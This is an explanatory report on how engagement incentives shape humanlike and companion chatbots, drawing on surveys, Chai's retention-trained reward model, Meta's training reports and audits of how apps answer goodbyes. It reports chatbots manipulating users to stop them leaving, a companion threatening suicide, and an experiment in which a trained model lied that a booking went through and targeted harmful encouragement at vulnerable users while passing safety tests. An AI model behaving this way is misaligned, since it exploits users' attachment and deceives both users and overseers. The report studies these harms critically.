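# Engagement incentives and ethical limits on humanlike chatbots

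## What makes a chatbot seem human, and how its maker earns money

A conversational agent, or chatbot, is software that converses with people in text or speech. Most chatbots today run on a large language model, a program that learns statistical patterns from a vast amount of human writing and composes replies by predicting which words are likely to come next. The replies sound human because people wrote the text the model learned from. A developer can emphasize that resemblance with a name, a warm voice or talk of feelings, or can reduce it. Emphasizing it can be profitable, because customers return to a chatbot whose company they enjoy. It can also lead them to confide in and depend on software that seems more human than it is.

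Companies sell two main kinds of chatbot. A general-purpose assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, handles many tasks, such as looking things up, drafting letters and writing code. A companion chatbot, such as Replika or Character.AI, is meant for a continuing social, emotional or romantic relationship. Two US states define companion chatbots in law, and *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) sets out how their definitions differ. California's covers systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many interactions. New York's requires that a system keep information from earlier sessions to personalise later ones, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and carry on a dialogue about personal matters. Both exclude customer-service bots.

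People use chatbots for companionship whether or not the products are marketed for it. Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), which studies technology for the state legislature, argues in *AI Chatbots* (2026) that policy should not separate "AI companions" from other chatbots that people use for companionship. Its best evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that only 5% of people who reported using AI for emotional support used a product marketed for companionship. Nearly everyone else used a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT. Rules that cover only companion apps would therefore miss most of the behaviour that worries lawmakers.

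### How many people use chatbots

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February, found that 49% use chatbots and 24% use them daily. Far more adults use ChatGPT (44%) than Character.AI (3%). One in ten adults turned to a chatbot for emotional support or advice, and 4% did so for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five get emotional support from chatbots, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

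Other polls give higher numbers. In May, *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 65% of US adults had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Three months of growth and a differently worded question probably don't explain the whole gap with Pew, so the share of adults who use these models can't be estimated much more precisely than between half and two thirds.

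Estimates of companionship vary far more, because pollsters define it differently. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) puts "AI companion users" at 27% of adult internet users in the United States, but that includes anyone who had used a language model to amuse themselves. Only 20% of the group had used one for company when lonely, and 9% for romantic chat. The 20% amounts to a little over 5% of adult internet users, which is close to Pew's 4%.

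Gallup surveyed over 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that a third had used AI as a companion (Gault, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 2026). Those who had were lonelier than those who had not, but Gallup could not tell whether loneliness had led them to chatbots or chatbots had made them lonelier. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so few had only chatbots to talk to.

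### Four groups of humanlike traits

A humanlike trait is any feature of a chatbot that invites people to see it as a person. Anthropomorphism is the response of attributing human qualities to something that is not human. Humanlike traits can usefully be sorted by what they imitate.

*Form* covers a chatbot's name, face, voice and gender. An app might present "Emma", with a portrait and a young woman's voice. Some users choose these features themselves. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey, 19% of companion users had named their chatbot and 16% had given it a gender, more often female than male.

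*Language* covers the word "I", small talk, and imperfections of speech. Court documents from a 2024 Texas case, summarised by Rijo, give examples from Character.AI: "um" and "uh", typing indicators, and pauses that imitate a person composing a message, none of which makes an answer more accurate.

*Claimed inner life* covers a chatbot's claims to have feelings, wishes or a biography, such as "I was nervous about telling you this" or "I grew up by the sea".

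*Relationship* covers memory, affection and the role of friend or partner. A chatbot that asks a user how last week's job interview went has this trait, even if it never mentions feelings of its own.

When a developer combines such traits into one consistent character, with its own name and manner, the result is a persona.

Researchers who measure these traits group them in similar ways. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) tracks 14 behaviours in four categories: claims to be a person, claims to have a body, expressions of internal states, and relationship-building. It covers only text, not voices or faces. Its most useful distinction is between how a chatbot describes itself and how it behaves towards the user. A chatbot can say plainly that it is software and then act as a devoted friend in the next line. Disclosure, meaning telling users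 that they are dealing with an AI, corrects the chatbot's self-description but does not change how it behaves towards them.

*Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) suggests that chatbots' courtesy and empathetic replies are design choices, while their vivid descriptions of experience and talk of making decisions may have emerged by accident from training on human writing. A developer who adds no persona may still end up with a chatbot that talks about its experiences, and would have to train it not to. The paper also reports that technical questions mostly drew language acknowledging the system's limits, while emotional questions drew rich empathy. A company that tested its chatbot only on coding problems would therefore wrongly conclude that humanlike behavior was not a concern.

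### Why people respond socially to machines

People treated chatbots as company long before the programs were good at conversation. In January 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA, a program that picked out keywords in what a person typed and fitted them into ready-made sentences. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who turns the patient's statements into questions. Someone who typed "I am unhappy" might be asked about being unhappy. The program did little more than this, but people confided in it. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone.

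In the 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University tested this kind of anecdote in experiments, under the phrase "computers are social actors". In one, students had a tutoring session on a computer and then rated how well it had taught them, some on the same computer and others on a second one. Those who answered on the same computer gave kinder ratings, much as people soften a judgment when the person they are judging asks for it. Yet the students, who were experienced computer users, denied that they would ever be polite to a computer.

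Nass and Youngme Moon argued in 2000 that people apply social rules without thinking when a machine uses words, responds to what came before, and fills a role that a human normally fills. A modern chatbot offers all three cues. But the effect may wear off with familiarity. When Evelien Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment in 2023, people no longer showed the courtesy to a desktop computer. The same may happen with chatbots, but they supply far stronger cues than a 1990s tutoring program did.

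Disclosure can correct a user's false belief that a chatbot is human, but much of the social response to chatbots never depended on that belief. Weizenbaum's secretary and Nass's students knew they were dealing with computers and still responded socially.

### Where the money comes from

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four sources of revenue for the company: consumer subscriptions, products for businesses, usage charges to developers who build on its models, and advertising. Companion apps also earn money from in-app purchases. Investors fund most of these companies in the expectation of later revenue. These sources differ greatly in how much they reward time spent in conversation.

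Advertising is the most direct case, since every further message is another chance to show an ad. OpenAI's advertising business reached an annualized rate of $1 billion in August 2026, less than 200 days after launch. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that the company's finance chief gave a figure of $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales, though this projects a shopping peak over a whole year, and the rate before the holidays was $2 billion. Some conversations are worth more to advertisers than others. OpenAI tells advertisers that people come to ChatGPT with clear goals, such as choosing software or planning a renovation. An hour of late-night consolation produces many messages, but perhaps few that advertisers would want to place ads beside.

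Subscriptions work differently, because a subscriber on a flat fee pays the same for ten minutes as for ten hours, and the ten hours cost the company more in computing. The company needs subscribers not to cancel and free users to start paying, but few free users do. Rijo cites an estimate that under 5% of companion-app users subscribe. The share is somewhat higher for ChatGPT. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item from December 2026 that cites Bloomberg, gives more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying ones, or roughly one in twelve. Advertising is so tempting because the large majority of users don't pay.

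In-app purchases depend on users returning and on how much they care about the character. Linky AI, a small app, took in $700,000 in one month through the Apple and Google stores, according to Indicator's *AI companion apps are a nonconsensual nightmare*.

Investors often look at the number of users first. OpenAI aimed to reach 1 billion weekly users by the end of 2025, but Hess (2026), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*, reported in July that it was only then about to get there. Companion apps can be valued far above their sales. Google paid roughly $2.7 billion in a licensing deal with Character.AI in August 2024. By July 2025, consumers had spent $221 million on all companion apps, according to the data firm Appfigures. Google was certainly not paying for the subscription income, though it was not paying purely for an audience either, because it was also rehiring Character.AI's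 founders.

### What a small change in churn is worth

Churn is the share of paying customers who cancel in a given month. Retention is the share of users still using a product a given number of days after they first used it. Small changes in churn are worth a lot of money, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a companion app charges $9.99 a month, which is the price of Character.AI's paid tier, and loses 20% of its subscribers every month. A new subscriber pays for the first month, has an 80% chance of paying for a second, a 64% chance of paying for a third, and so on. The expected number of payments is the sum of that series:

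1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 1 / 0.2 = 5 months

So the average subscriber brings in about $50. If the company cuts churn to 15%, the expected lifetime becomes 1 / 0.15, or about 6.7 months, and revenue per subscriber rises to about $67. Cutting churn by five percentage points therefore raises revenue per subscriber by a third, with no new customers and no change in price. To earn as much at the old churn rate, the company would have to charge $13.32 a month.

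Real churn isn't constant, since casual customers tend to leave early and committed ones stay for a long time, but lower churn still means that customers stay longer on average. Equal cuts in churn also add more time as churn falls. At a constant monthly rate, going from 15% to 10% would raise the expected lifetime from about 6.7 months to ten. A product manager who finds that users stay longer when the chatbot says it missed them has therefore found a way to earn more money. The developers of Chai, a companion app, trained a reward model to score a chatbot's replies and pick out those likely to keep people talking.

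### Why engagement can rise without any benefit

Engagement is how much people use a product, measured in minutes, messages or sessions. It is easy to count and somewhat informative, because people tend to stop using things that are useless to them. But it shows only that people stayed, not why. An assistant that solves a tax question in two minutes scores worse on minutes than one that takes twenty. A lonely person may talk to a chatbot every night because the talk helps or because it has become easier than phoning a friend, and the usage log looks the same in both cases.

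Several design features raise engagement without improving the chatbot. JCOTS lists replies that end in a follow-up question or a "teaser", rewards for logging in every day, and expressions of distress when the user wants to leave. Such a design is a dark pattern when it steers users into acting against their own intentions or interests. Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy or their interests, can have the same effect even if nobody planned it. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey, 35% of companion users thought their chatbot sometimes agreed with them too much, and 27% thought it sometimes wanted to keep them talking.

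After using AI, 77% of the same people often or sometimes felt better and 16% felt worse. This counts in the chatbots' favour, though feeling better after a conversation is weak evidence of how someone is doing months later. JCOTS describes one study of chatbots built to treat mental health conditions in which symptoms of depression and anxiety improved after two months, but the benefit was negligible by three months. In another study, with about 3,000 participants, uncritical affirmation from an AI made later dealings with people feel more effortful. But JCOTS concedes that there is little evidence yet that particular design features cause harm across the population, and that follow-up questions are sometimes simply useful.

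Critics of humanlike design have four main concerns. The first is deception, since users may believe they are talking to a human, or to a machine that truly has the feelings it describes. The second is emotional dependence, which means relying on a chatbot for support so heavily that it harms the user or displaces human contact. The third is exploitation of attachment, where the company uses an existing bond to sell something, collect private information or stop the user from leaving. The fourth is gender stereotyping, where developers give a servile or endlessly available persona a woman's name and voice, repeating old ideas about women's roles. Some critics would remove humanlike traits altogether, while defenders answer that warmth helps make a chatbot useful.

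## Chai's experiment in training a chatbot to keep people talking

On the companion app Chai, people talk to characters that play friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), a preprint from the company behind the app, argues that the critical thing to optimise in a social chatbot is how engaging and entertaining it is. The models it describes are tiny by today's standards, and the preprint is still a draft, with a few results printed as "X%". But it gives the formulas, the data and the results of tests on real customers, which companion companies rarely publish.

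Developers had measured conversation length before. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) reported that sessions with XiaoIce, a chatbot Microsoft released in China in 2014, averaged 23 turns, and cited their length as evidence of the chatbot's value to users. Chai went further and used conversation length to decide what its chatbot would say.

### From chat logs to a reply

The team started with GPT-J 6B, an openly available language model with six billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They used a version fine-tuned, or trained further, on novels and other literature because training on ordinary dialogue had produced bland replies.

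Next they needed examples of engaging and unengaging replies. Paying people to judge them is slow and expensive, so the team inferred the judgments from what users did. In a conversation of L exchanges, the label y of the chatbot's i-th reply is:

y_i = 1 if i ≤ L − K

y_i = 0 if i > L − K

K is the number of replies at the end of a conversation that count as failures. With K = 1, only the last reply before the user left is a failure, and every earlier reply is a success regardless of its content. These labels are crude because they don't distinguish a user who left out of boredom from one whose bus arrived, though much of that noise averages out over millions of conversations.

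The team then trained a reward model on the labels. Writing r for the chatbot's replies and u for the user's messages, its score is:

R(r_i) = P(y_i = 1 | r_i, u_1 … u_i, r_1 … r_(i−1))

The score is the estimated probability that the user will keep talking, given this reply and the conversation before it. The reward model in the main tests was a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an older language model, and was about a fiftieth of the chatbot's size.

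When a user sends a message, the chatbot drafts N different replies, the reward model scores each one, and the app sends the highest scorer:

r = argmax R(r′), over the N candidates r′

Engineers call this best-of-N sampling, and Chai used N = 4 by default. The method filters the chatbot's responses without changing its parameters.

### What the tests on users found

Chai's main short-term measure was mean conversation length, the average number of user messages per session. For a set D of conversations, where |C| is the number of exchanges in conversation C:

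MCL(D) = (1 / |D|) × Σ |C|

The team counted only conversations of up to 100 messages, because a few very long ones would have dominated the average. Half of the conversations on one day in October 2022 ended within ten messages, but 1.2% ran past 500 and 0.1% past 5,000. The cut-off makes statistical sense, but it also excludes the conversations where emotional dependence would be most likely to show.

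The training data came from 50 million partial conversations, each ending in a reply from the chatbot. The team evaluated a reward model with A/B tests, which assign users at random to different versions of a product. Tests of conversation length usually lasted twelve hours, while retention tests followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for thirty days.

Each tenfold increase in training examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in mean conversation length. With 24 million examples, the gain reached 50%. About 14 points of that came from letting the reward model read more of the conversation. Making the reward model ten times larger added only 5 points. A company with more conversations to train on therefore has an advantage that a rival can't easily match with a bigger model, and longer conversations supply more data. In a later blog post, Chai reported about 6 million conversation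 endings a day to train on, along with 14 million "retries", where a user presses a button to get a different reply.

The retries turned out to matter a great deal. In one thirty-day test, Irvine and colleagues compared three reward models with no reward model at all:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
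| The user does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

According to the paper's abstract, conversations grew by up to 70%, which "translates to" a rise of more than 30% in retention. The paper's table shows a weaker link between the two. The model that raised retention by 30.3% lengthened conversations by only 16.8%, and the model that lengthened them most raised retention least. Predicting retries alone raised retention about twice as much as predicting continuation alone. Predicting both may have raised it slightly more, but the margins of error, about 4.5 points on each figure, overlap.

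This is the paper's best evidence for a benign interpretation of the gain in retention, much of which may have come simply from sparing people replies they disliked. Still, users' ratings were of little use to the company. A reward model trained to predict the top four-star rating lengthened conversations by a statistically negligible 1.2%, partly because 84% of rated replies already had four stars.

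### How a needy reply can win

Suppose a user writes that it is late and they should probably sleep. The chatbot drafts four replies, and the reward model estimates how likely the user is to answer each. The replies and scores are invented:

| Candidate reply | Estimated chance that the user continues |
|---|---|
| "Good night, sleep well." | 0.20 |
| "Sleep well. Tell me tomorrow how the interview went." | 0.28 |
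| "Before you go, did you ever call your sister back?" | 0.55 |
| "Already? I waited all day for you. I hate it when you leave." | 0.70 |

The app sends the last message, though nobody at the company asked for a needy chatbot. The chatbot can write the line because lovers in novels often say such things, and the line scores well because users in the logs tended to answer similar messages, perhaps out of guilt. Penalising retries would help only with users who find the line annoying enough to reject, because users who feel guilty reply instead.

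Choosing the highest-scoring draft also makes rare kinds of reply more common. If 5% of the chatbot's drafts in this situation are needy and a needy draft always scores highest, a user sees a needy reply 5% of the time without a reward model, 19% of the time when the model picks from four drafts (1 − 0.95⁴), and 56% of the time when it picks from sixteen. Irvine and colleagues found that going from four drafts to sixteen lengthened conversations by a further 13.6%, but they kept to four because generating more drafts takes more computing and delays the reply.

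The paper did not measure users' wellbeing or examine whether the winning replies were manipulative, so it can't show that Chai's reward model favoured needy lines. Researchers later audited how Chai and other apps respond when users say goodbye. Chat logs from other users make it plausible that the model favoured such lines. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that the rest of the conversation ran more than twice as long on average after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, and over 50% longer after a message in which the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. These are correlations, and people who want a romance may talk for longer whatever the chatbot says.

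Evidence on wellbeing is also correlational. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed chatbot users twice and found that those who used them most intensively at first tended to do so later. Sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower wellbeing.

### What models learn from user feedback

Best-of-N can only choose among replies that the chatbot already produces, but reinforcement learning can teach it new habits by changing its parameters so that it produces high-scoring replies more often. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what those habits might be. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with other language models playing the users.

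In one setting, simulated users wanted encouragement for something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded the chatbot for giving it. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to encourage them. In another, a user asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through.

Williams and colleagues got a more worrying result when they changed the first setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, while the rest rewarded sound advice. The trained model gave sound advice to nearly everyone and harmful encouragement to the 2%, whom it identified from cues in their background descriptions. Some descriptions hinted that the user was gullible or over-dependent, which made those users easier to identify, but the result held without such hints. An average over all users would hardly show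 the problem, and the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples to the training data, even when they made up three quarters of it, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved scores on the safety tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting it stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

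No real people took part in the experiment, an obvious limitation that the researchers concede. They also say that one of their settings, in which users tried something harmful and then enjoyed it, was unrealistic. The experiment can't be used to estimate how often commercial chatbots manipulate people. But it shows that manipulation can emerge without anyone intending it, as long as a small minority of users reward it, and it is easy to believe that some would.

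### How companies train companion chatbots now

Chai moved on to reinforcement learning within months of its paper. According to Chai's timeline, in May 2023 it retrained its model to "decrease the probability a chat session ends". It doubled the number of drafts to eight that December. Chai credits a newer reinforcement-learning method with a 15% rise in engagement in March 2025. In November 2025 it began research on larger models "with the goal of increasing user revenue and screentime", and it reports that both rose by 25% the next month. By July 2026, Chai (2026) put its annual recurring revenue at $100 million. Its chief executive called the latest version of the app its safest yet.

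The fullest recent account comes from Meta, which lets users create and talk to AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind these characters. In week-long A/B tests, seven of the eight versions released to the public raised engagement. The largest increases were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much they used them when they did.

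Meta trained a model to predict whether a user would write again within ten minutes, which is close to Chai's original label. But it used the prediction only to help choose training examples, and relied mainly on paid annotators who ranked replies by how engaging they were. The engineers had found that training directly on user signals caused problems. For instance, people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and pleasantries are common, so a model trained on thumbs-up learns to flatter. Nie and colleagues compare this to the sycophancy OpenAI had found in ChatGPT.

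Meta also reports a failure. The reward model scored version 12's replies higher than its predecessor's 71% of the time, an unusually high rate, yet people who used the characters used them 2.9% less. Version 12 had fitted the quirks of the reward model, and it overused emojis. Meta now treats a rate above 65% as a warning. This check is sensible, but it only catches over-optimisation that puts users off. A manipulative habit that kept them talking would look like progress, and the report gives no measure of wellbeing that might reveal it. The safety classifiers and adversarial tests Meta runs before a release could catch the cruder cases.

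MiniMax, the Chinese developer of the companion app Talkie, relied until mid-2024 on measures such as session time and number of turns. It found them too slow, according to its *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live*, and built an automated test that penalises faults such as replies without "hooks" that invite an answer. It also uses best-of-N sampling to pick the most engaging turns for its synthetic training conversations. It writes that "we continuously deepen emotional bonds". Company documents reportedly put average use of Talkie and its Chinese counterpart at more than 70 minutes a day, according to IANS's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026). Apple removed the app that November over sexual messages to children.

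Most companies publish much less than Chai. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) notes that companion platforms rarely disclose what they reward in training, so its researchers tried to infer those rewards from how the chatbots replied to vulnerable users.

Training for retention can take users' welfare into account. Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash, also trains on the predicted probability that a user will return. But *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes combining that prediction with signals about users' welfare, which limit how the chatbot may increase the probability of return. The argument for still including retention is that people can't benefit from support they have stopped using, and Ash's heavier users did improve more on a standard depression questionnaire. That might be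 because Ash helps, or because people who are getting better find it easier to keep using it.

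## How companion apps answer when users say goodbye

Companies that train chatbots for retention rarely publish what those chatbots say to customers. The end of a conversation is a good place to look, because once a user types "I have to go", a reply that works against that intention is fairly easy to recognise. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a Harvard Business School working paper, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied goodbyes by counting them, auditing six apps and running three experiments.

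An app can exploit a goodbye only if people say it, so the researchers first searched three sets of chats for 60 farewell expressions, including "gtg" and "ttyl". They found one in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, a chatbot that has been online since 2008, in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with the wellbeing app Flourish, and in 11.8% of 2,198 conversations from an earlier experiment on loneliness. Most people left without saying goodbye, but more than half of the longest conversations included a farewell expression. The share was higher in long conversations partly because the search covered every message, and a longer chat has more places for a "bye" to appear.

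### What six apps replied

For the audit, OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user. After four exchanges it sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers recorded the chatbot's next reply. They did this 200 times with each app. Two of the researchers then sorted the replies into six tactics and agreed almost perfectly.

PolyBuzz answered 59% of goodbyes with at least one of the tactics, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.AI 26.5% and Chai 13.5%. Flourish never used any. The average for the first five is 37.4%, and including Flourish would lower it to 31%. The abstract of an earlier version of the paper gave 43%. The current abstract gives 37%, which matches the results, but the phrase "nearly half" remains in the discussion.

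| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already? We were just starting to get to know each other!" | 34.2% |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21.1% |
| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 19.8% |
| Fear of missing out | "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 15.5% |
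| Restraint | "Grabs you by the arm before you can leave" | 13.4% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on as though the user had not said it | 3.2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics. The most common tactic is also among the mildest, and people say "leaving already?" to friends without manipulating them. The set-up may have encouraged it. The researchers told GPT-4o, which simulated the user, to keep the chat going with follow-up questions and comments, so the user showed interest for four turns and then abruptly left. A chatbot imitating a person might well sound surprised at that, though it is harder to excuse "I exist solely for you" in this way.

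### What kept people in the conversation

To find out whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults from a paid online panel chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion built on GPT-4. The software then told them to send one of three ready-made farewells. Jessie answered with either a plain goodbye or one of five tactics (the researchers did not test ignoring the goodbye). Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

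| Jessie's reply | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent | Words written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 15.9 | 0.23 | 2.5 |
| Fear of missing out | 97.8 | 3.60 | 17.4 |
| Restraint | 63.3 | 1.59 | 16.1 |
| Pressure to respond | 55.1 | 1.46 | 13.8 |
| Premature exit | 43.1 | 0.98 | 10.5 |
| Emotional neglect | 41.7 | 0.93 | 9.9 |

Every tactic outperformed the plain goodbye on all three measures. The paper's headline figure, up to 14 times as much engagement, comes from the messages people sent after the fear-of-missing-out line, which works by making them curious. The multiple is so large because people who got a plain goodbye sent almost no messages. Those who got the fear-of-missing-out line stayed about 80 seconds longer.

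The comparison also makes the tactics look somewhat more effective than they are. "Goodbye and take care" closes a conversation, while each of the five tactics leaves the user something to answer. The hook, for example, promises "one more thing" that users can only hear by writing back. No group got a friendly, harmless question, such as whether to talk again tomorrow, and any reply that invites an answer may produce some of the same effect.

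Participants also rated how they had felt on reading Jessie's reply. Curiosity explained why people kept chatting after the hook. Anger explained some of the extra messages and words under all five tactics, but none of the extra time, which is consistent with people sending a quick retort and leaving. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of these effects. The word counts fit this pattern, since people who got the hook wrote about five words per message ("Sure what is it?"), compared with about ten for those who got the reply in which Jessie grabs their arm.

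The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people had written back. Three quarters of them said again that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. One participant, whom Jessie had just refused to let go, offered to return "after 8:00 pm EST". All of them knew that Jessie was an AI, but many were still polite, like the students in Nass's experiments. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, says in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) that very few users are unaware that they are talking to a chatbot.

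A second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the hook with a plain goodbye after either five or fifteen minutes of chat. The hook worked equally well after both. It raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale and left enjoyment at about 57, which is the paper's clearest evidence that people did not stay for pleasure. However, the enjoyment questions measured how much fun people expected to have if they continued, not how much they had. The results after five and fifteen minutes are also weak evidence about a user who has confided in the same character for a year.

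Unlike an app's customers, the paid panel members also had no bond with Jessie and said goodbye because the software prompted them to. The experiment could overstate the effect, since nobody had to be somewhere else, or understate it, since panel members usually want to finish and move on to the next paid task.

### What the tactics cost a company

In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from an invented app, "Companiona", and rated the company on 100-point scales. Their intention to stop using the app averaged 46 after a neutral reply, 74 after restraint, 70 after emotional neglect and 60 after pressure to respond. Their intention to warn other people about the app averaged 35, 67, 62 and 52 after the same four replies. Premature exit and the curiosity hook had no statistically significant effect on either intention.

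The results on legal liability are weaker. Readers rated the company's liability at 58 even after the neutral reply, which may reflect a general distrust of such apps. Restraint and neglect raised the rating to 76. Readers were much less inclined to think the company deserved to be sued, with average ratings of 17 after the neutral reply and 37 after restraint.

The curiosity hook kept people in the chat longest and did the company no measurable harm. De Freitas told Karpas that people are bad at noticing it, which goes a little further than the data. Readers rated the hook as more manipulative than the neutral reply, but they didn't hold it against the company. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a later summary, De Freitas (2026) adds that people who perceive a manipulative intent are less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity. Teaching users to recognise the hook might therefore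 help, though it would leave them to protect themselves.

A company that measured how its chatbot's goodbye replies affected both time spent in the app and cancellations would probably drop the replies in which the chatbot grabs the user's arm and keep those that make the user curious enough to stay. A/B tests like those at Chai and Meta could lead to this result without anyone deciding to manipulate users.

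### Whether companies mean to do it

De Freitas and colleagues often write as if the apps use these tactics on purpose, but they leave open where the behaviour comes from. It could come from training for engagement or from a developer's instructions to the chatbot, or it could be a side effect of fine-tuning.

Their own numbers count against a carefully engineered farewell. The curiosity hook appeared in only about 6% of all goodbyes across the five apps, and restraint, the tactic that people resented most, appeared almost as often. A company that had optimised this moment would have a very different mix. Advertising doesn't explain the pattern well either. PolyBuzz and Talkie carried ads and had the highest rates, but Chai carried ads too and had the lowest of the five, despite having trained its models for years to keep people talking. (The Chai figure needs some caution. The researchers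 reached Chai and Flourish through a programming interface and the other four through the apps themselves, and those two had the lowest rates.)

On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and users create many of the characters on such platforms. A user chatting with a jealous vampire may want the vampire to block the door when they try to leave. Some of the restraint replies therefore look more like fiction than a sales technique, but the company still chooses which characters to promote and whether a character may ignore a user who wants to stop.

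Flourish is the paper's evidence that companion apps can let people leave. It used none of these tactics in 200 goodbyes, so its true rate is very probably below 1.5%. That is enough to show that the tactics aren't inevitable, but one app can't show why Flourish avoids them. It is a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a social purpose, and it sold no premium add-ons at the time. But it also presents a single wellness companion and presumably has its own instructions and safety rules, any of which could account for the difference. Replika also centres on a single supportive companion, and its rate was 31%.

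The companies' intent matters for blame, but less for deciding what to do next. Whatever the cause, an instruction about how to answer a goodbye is easy to write and test. The companies have also been able to read these results since 2025, so ignorance is now a weaker excuse. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper on teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, offers suitable wording that tells the chatbot to let conversations end naturally and not to imply that the AI has needs the user must satisfy.

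### What long-term users describe

None of the participants in the Harvard experiments were in a relationship with a chatbot. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults, and 13 of them shared excerpts from their chats. Some used companion apps, while others used ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek.

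Several participants had encountered the tactics described in the audit. A woman who had decided to delete Replika after an exam said its farewell made her "second-guess everything". When she logged back in years later to take part in the study, it told her it had missed her. Another woman tried to leave a possessive Character.AI companion, and it threatened to kill itself. The threat may have been in character, because a user had based the companion on a mentally ill figure from a book she didn't know. It still left her scared to try such a relationship again. While a third woman was visiting her boyfriend, her companion sent phone notifications asking why she was with someone else.

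Some follow-ups are less sinister. When one man left for school, his ChatGPT companion told him it wanted to hear that evening how his day had gone. The message let him leave while giving him a reason to come back.

The interviews cast doubt on the laboratory finding that guilt had no effect. De Freitas and colleagues had warned that guilt might need more closeness than a single chat provides, and Chen and Hiniker's participants did feel responsible for their companions. One woman swore her love every morning to a companion that kept expressing doubt about it, and came to think it might need company more than she did. The sixteen participants were volunteers who had answered posts on Reddit, RedNote and Discord or had already written publicly about their experiences, so the interviews can't show how common this is. They do suggest that the needy tactics, which performed worst on strangers,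 may work better on people who are attached.

### An audit beyond the conversation

Features other than a chatbot's replies can also make it harder for customers to leave. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined companion apps as whole products. The team, based mainly at Trinity College Dublin, listed over 130 apps, drawing partly on the Irish and UK Google Play stores. From those focused on customisable relationships, they chose the five with the most users: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. The results describe the apps as of November 2025.

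One researcher followed a script through each app in three rounds. The first round covered signing up and creating a character, the second covered every free feature, and the third covered buying a subscription, using the features it unlocked and cancelling it. The researcher also stayed away for 4 and then 25 hours to see what the app would do. For the second and third rounds, two researchers independently annotated each recording and then compared their annotations.

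The researchers recorded 276 dark patterns, counting any interface that benefits the designer at the user's expense, whether or not anyone intended it. Of these, 87 concerned information, such as vague prices or a claim of "infinite" memory, and 100 concerned choices, most often a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X". The other 89 fitted no established category. The researchers disagreed about 12% of these 89, twice the overall rate, often over whether an ordinary sales technique had gone far enough to count.

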